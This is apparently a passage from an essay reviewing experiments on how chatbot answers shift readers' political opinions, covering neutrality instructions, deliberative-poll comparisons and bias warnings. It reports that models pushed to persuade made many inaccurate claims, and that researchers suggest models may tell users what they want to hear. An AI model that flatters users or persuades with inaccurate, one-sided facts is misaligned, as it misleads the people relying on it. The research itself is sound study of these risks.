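More claims also meant more mistakes. With the information strategy, 62% of the claims from a 2025 version of GPT-4o were accurate, compared with 78% under the other strategies. People were persuaded by text that looked factual and was supposed to draw on evidence, but many of its claims were inaccurate.

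Readers can be moved without emotional language, so removing it from a one-sided answer won't reliably stop the answer from swaying them. The flat version may even contain more checkable claims per sentence than the loaded one.

The size of the effects doesn't carry over to ordinary questions. A model told to persuade picks facts from one side and can choose each one to meet the listener's last objection, while a model answering an ordinary question may mention facts that support different sides. The loss of accuracy may not carry over either. It occurred when models were pushed to supply more and more facts to persuade with, whereas a request for just the facts usually produces a shorter answer. A user who asked for twenty facts on one side of an obscure dispute might see a similar loss, but the experiments didn't test that.

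### Models left to answer normally

A team that included the Yale sociologist Daniel Karell studied how people responded to accounts of two episodes in American history, the Seattle general strike of 1919 and the student strikes that began in California in 1968. Some participants read a summary from GPT-4o and others read text based on Wikipedia. Those who read the ordinary GPT-4o summaries, written without any instruction to take a side, expressed somewhat more liberal opinions afterwards.

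This is close to what a worried user has in mind, since the summaries were supposed to inform and readers' opinions still differed depending on which one they read. But the GPT-4o and Wikipedia summaries differ in wording, selection and ordering, so we can't tell from the comparison which of these made the difference, or which text was slanted. The gap would be the same if GPT-4o leaned left, if Wikipedia leaned right, or if GPT-4o included relevant facts that Wikipedia left out.

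An older experiment illustrates how hard it is to interpret such a shift. In *Biased LLMs can Influence Political Decision-Making*, Fisher, Feng and colleagues (2024) had 299 Democrats and Republicans talk with a version of GPT-3.5 made to be liberal, conservative or neutral. The neutral version declined to take a position on 76% of the items in a political quiz. Yet on two obscure topics that liberals tend to support, it moved members of both parties so far in a liberal direction that the openly liberal version had no additional effect.

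One of those topics was the Lacey Act of 1900, an American law against trade in illegally taken wildlife. About four in five participants began by asking what their topic was. Someone who had never heard of the Lacey Act may well like it more after learning what it prohibits, which is harmless. The shift might also have come from selective facts, or from answering the same question twice, since every participant talked with some version of the model.

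Aldahoul and colleagues asked 1,523 Americans about gun control, immigration, policing and taxes. Most answers came after a three-minute conversation with a language model, but some people had no conversation. For each topic, the researchers had picked models whose answers to survey questions leaned especially far to the left or right.

| What the model was told | What happened to opinions |
|---|---|
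| To argue an assigned side | Moved toward that side by 10.6 percentage points more than with an uninstructed model |
| Only to stay on the topic | No detectable movement toward the model's side (−0.2 points) |
| To present both sides | No detectable difference from people who had no conversation |

The middle row is reassuring, but there are two ways to explain it. People may resist a mild slant, or there may have been little slant to resist, since a model that leans one way when forced to choose an answer need not do so in open-ended answers. The second explanation is plausible, because in a separate part of the study a panel of model judges classed as neutral between 64% and 81% of the answers that six sets of models gave to real users' political questions. The experiment could also have missed small effects, because it recorded only support or opposition and the researchers designed it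 to detect shifts above a size they chose in advance.

The last row is the closest anyone has come to measuring how a neutrality instruction affects readers' opinions. But the model that presented both sides, Claude 4.5 Sonnet, wasn't used in the other conditions, so there is no way to compare its effects with and without the instruction. The uninstructed models also had no measurable effect for the instruction to reduce.

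### Comparing models with citizens' assemblies

*DeliberationBench* (Hewitt, Kroner Dale and de Font-Reaulx, 2026) uses a different standard for benign influence, the deliberative poll, which the political scientist James Fishkin developed. Organisers survey a random sample of citizens, give them vetted and balanced briefing materials, let them discuss the issues in small groups and question competing experts, and then survey them again. The change shows roughly how people's views shift when they have time to look into a question.

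Hewitt and colleagues took 65 proposals from four such polls, on topics such as taxes, voting, energy and how chatbots should behave. They asked 4,088 Americans for their views on some of these proposals, had each person talk with one of six models, and then asked again. Three quarters of the participants discussed the proposals' topic, and the rest talked about travel. The only instruction given to the models discussing the proposals was to keep their name and maker secret.

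About 44% of those who discussed a political topic with a model said that the conversation had changed their views, and their individual answers moved by an average of 0.94 points on a scale from 0 to 10. Some of that movement would occur if people simply answered twice. More importantly, proposals that gained support in the deliberative polls also tended to gain support after these conversations. A link this strong would arise by chance about 2% of the time. The researchers found no evidence of a link among people who talked about travel.

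The gap between the average Democrat and the average Republican shrank by 0.31 points in the deliberative polls but barely changed (+0.03) after conversations with models. People's views also converged in the polls but became slightly more spread out after they talked with a model, though this increase wasn't significantly larger than among people who had talked about travel. Hewitt and colleagues suggest that models may tell users what they want to hear more often than a room of strangers would, but they did not test this.

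A match with deliberative polls is encouraging evidence about the direction of a model's influence, but weaker evidence about slant. A correlation ignores the size of the shifts, so a model that moved people three times too far on every proposal would match just as well. The polls also depend on what someone chose to put in the briefing materials, as Hewitt and colleagues acknowledge. If the briefings and the models' training text had the same gaps, the polls and the models would agree but both be skewed. Half of the 12 topics concerned chatbots, and the researchers left out immigration because the relevant information had changed since the polls.

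Aldahoul and colleagues tested whether people's views moved toward the positions a model takes when surveyed, and found no movement. Hewitt and colleagues did find some movement, but they were testing whether views shifted in the same direction as those of other people who had deliberated. Both findings can be right if an ordinary conversation teaches people something without persuading them to take the model's side.

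### When a change of opinion is learning

Whether an answer changes a reader's opinion is a bad test of its neutrality, though many people would use it. Suppose a tenant in Port Ellery has read only the union's leaflets, which contain the four favourable findings. By the earlier arithmetic, she gives a 94% probability that the cap did more good than harm. If a chatbot then gives her all eight findings, which is the fairest possible answer, her estimate should fall by 44 points to 50%, and she may well suspect the chatbot of favouring the landlords.

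If the chatbot repeats the four findings from the leaflets instead, she stays at 94%. That answer is as slanted as it could be, but an experiment that measured only the change in her opinion would show no effect.

A better test is whether the answer brings a reader closer to the view she would hold if she knew all the relevant evidence and kept her own values. This is easy to calculate in an invented city but hard anywhere else, so Hewitt and colleagues use a procedure as a stand-in. They don't treat it as final, because a model might know something the poll participants never heard, and they warn against training models to match the polls.

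Scholars of framing increasingly argue that readers who change their minds in response to a frame are usually being reasonable, not being tricked by the wording. Druckman concluded from the research up to 2001 that citizens mostly use frames in a competent and well-reasoned way, with isolated exceptions. Flusberg, Holmes and colleagues go further in a 2024 review, describing framing as unavoidable in communication and framing effects as a sensible response to messages that communicate different information.

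This is better evidence that readers are competent than that a "just the facts" answer is neutral. Flattening the tone would protect readers who were easily swayed by adjectives and ignored facts. The more readers respond to facts instead, the less a flat tone protects them from a one-sided selection of facts.

Most of these experiments measured support for a policy or candidate, not beliefs about the facts, so it is hard to tell whether readers learned anything. Researchers could find out more by asking readers about the evidence on both sides. Someone who learned from an answer about the rent cap should be able to say roughly what happened to both evictions and building permits. If she knows only about evictions, she formed her new opinion from half the evidence.

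### Whether a neutral tone lowers a reader's guard

Readers who suspect that a source is slanted can partly correct for it, so a neutral tone could make a one-sided answer more persuasive by making them less suspicious. In the invented table at the start of this section, the figure for the flat answer with four favourable findings would then be above 78% instead of 72%.

The best evidence for such an effect comes from an experiment by Matthew DiGiuseppe and Joshua Robison. About 2,100 Americans each talked with ChatGPT about a mistaken belief they held on economic policy. Some first read a short warning that the model was biased against their party. The warning reduced the model's persuasive effect by 28%, and people who had read it pushed back more. Because the researchers assigned the warning at random, suspicion probably caused the difference.

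In the GPT-3.5 experiment, however, participants who recognised that their model was biased changed their views about as much as those who didn't. Aldahoul and colleagues asked people in advance how neutral they thought language models were. Those who thought the models were neutral moved slightly less toward the model's side when it had no instructions and slightly more when it argued a case, but neither difference was statistically significant after correction for the number of tests. Hewitt and colleagues found that participants rated GPT-5 as less accurate and less compelling than most of the other models, yet it changed their views about as much.

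None of these comparisons randomly assigned who suspected bias. People who notice bias may, for instance, pay closer attention to everything the model writes, which could shift their views more. So the comparisons don't refute the experiment with the warning. They do suggest that noticing a slant protects readers less than being told about it beforehand, perhaps because a reader who spots a loaded word still doesn't know which facts are missing.

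Warning readers of bias makes a model's answers less persuasive, and instructing the model to be neutral makes its answers seem less slanted. These findings suggest but don't show that the instruction also makes answers more persuasive. The participants who read the warning learned that the model opposed their own party, which is a stronger reason for distrust than the word "lifeline" in an answer about rents. Removing a few such words might restore much less than 28% of an answer's influence.

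Making a reader less wary can also help her. The people in DiGiuseppe and Robison's experiment held mistaken beliefs, and those who distrusted the model kept more of them. When a calm tone makes people more willing to accept what they read, it helps them if the facts are a fair sample and hurts them otherwise.
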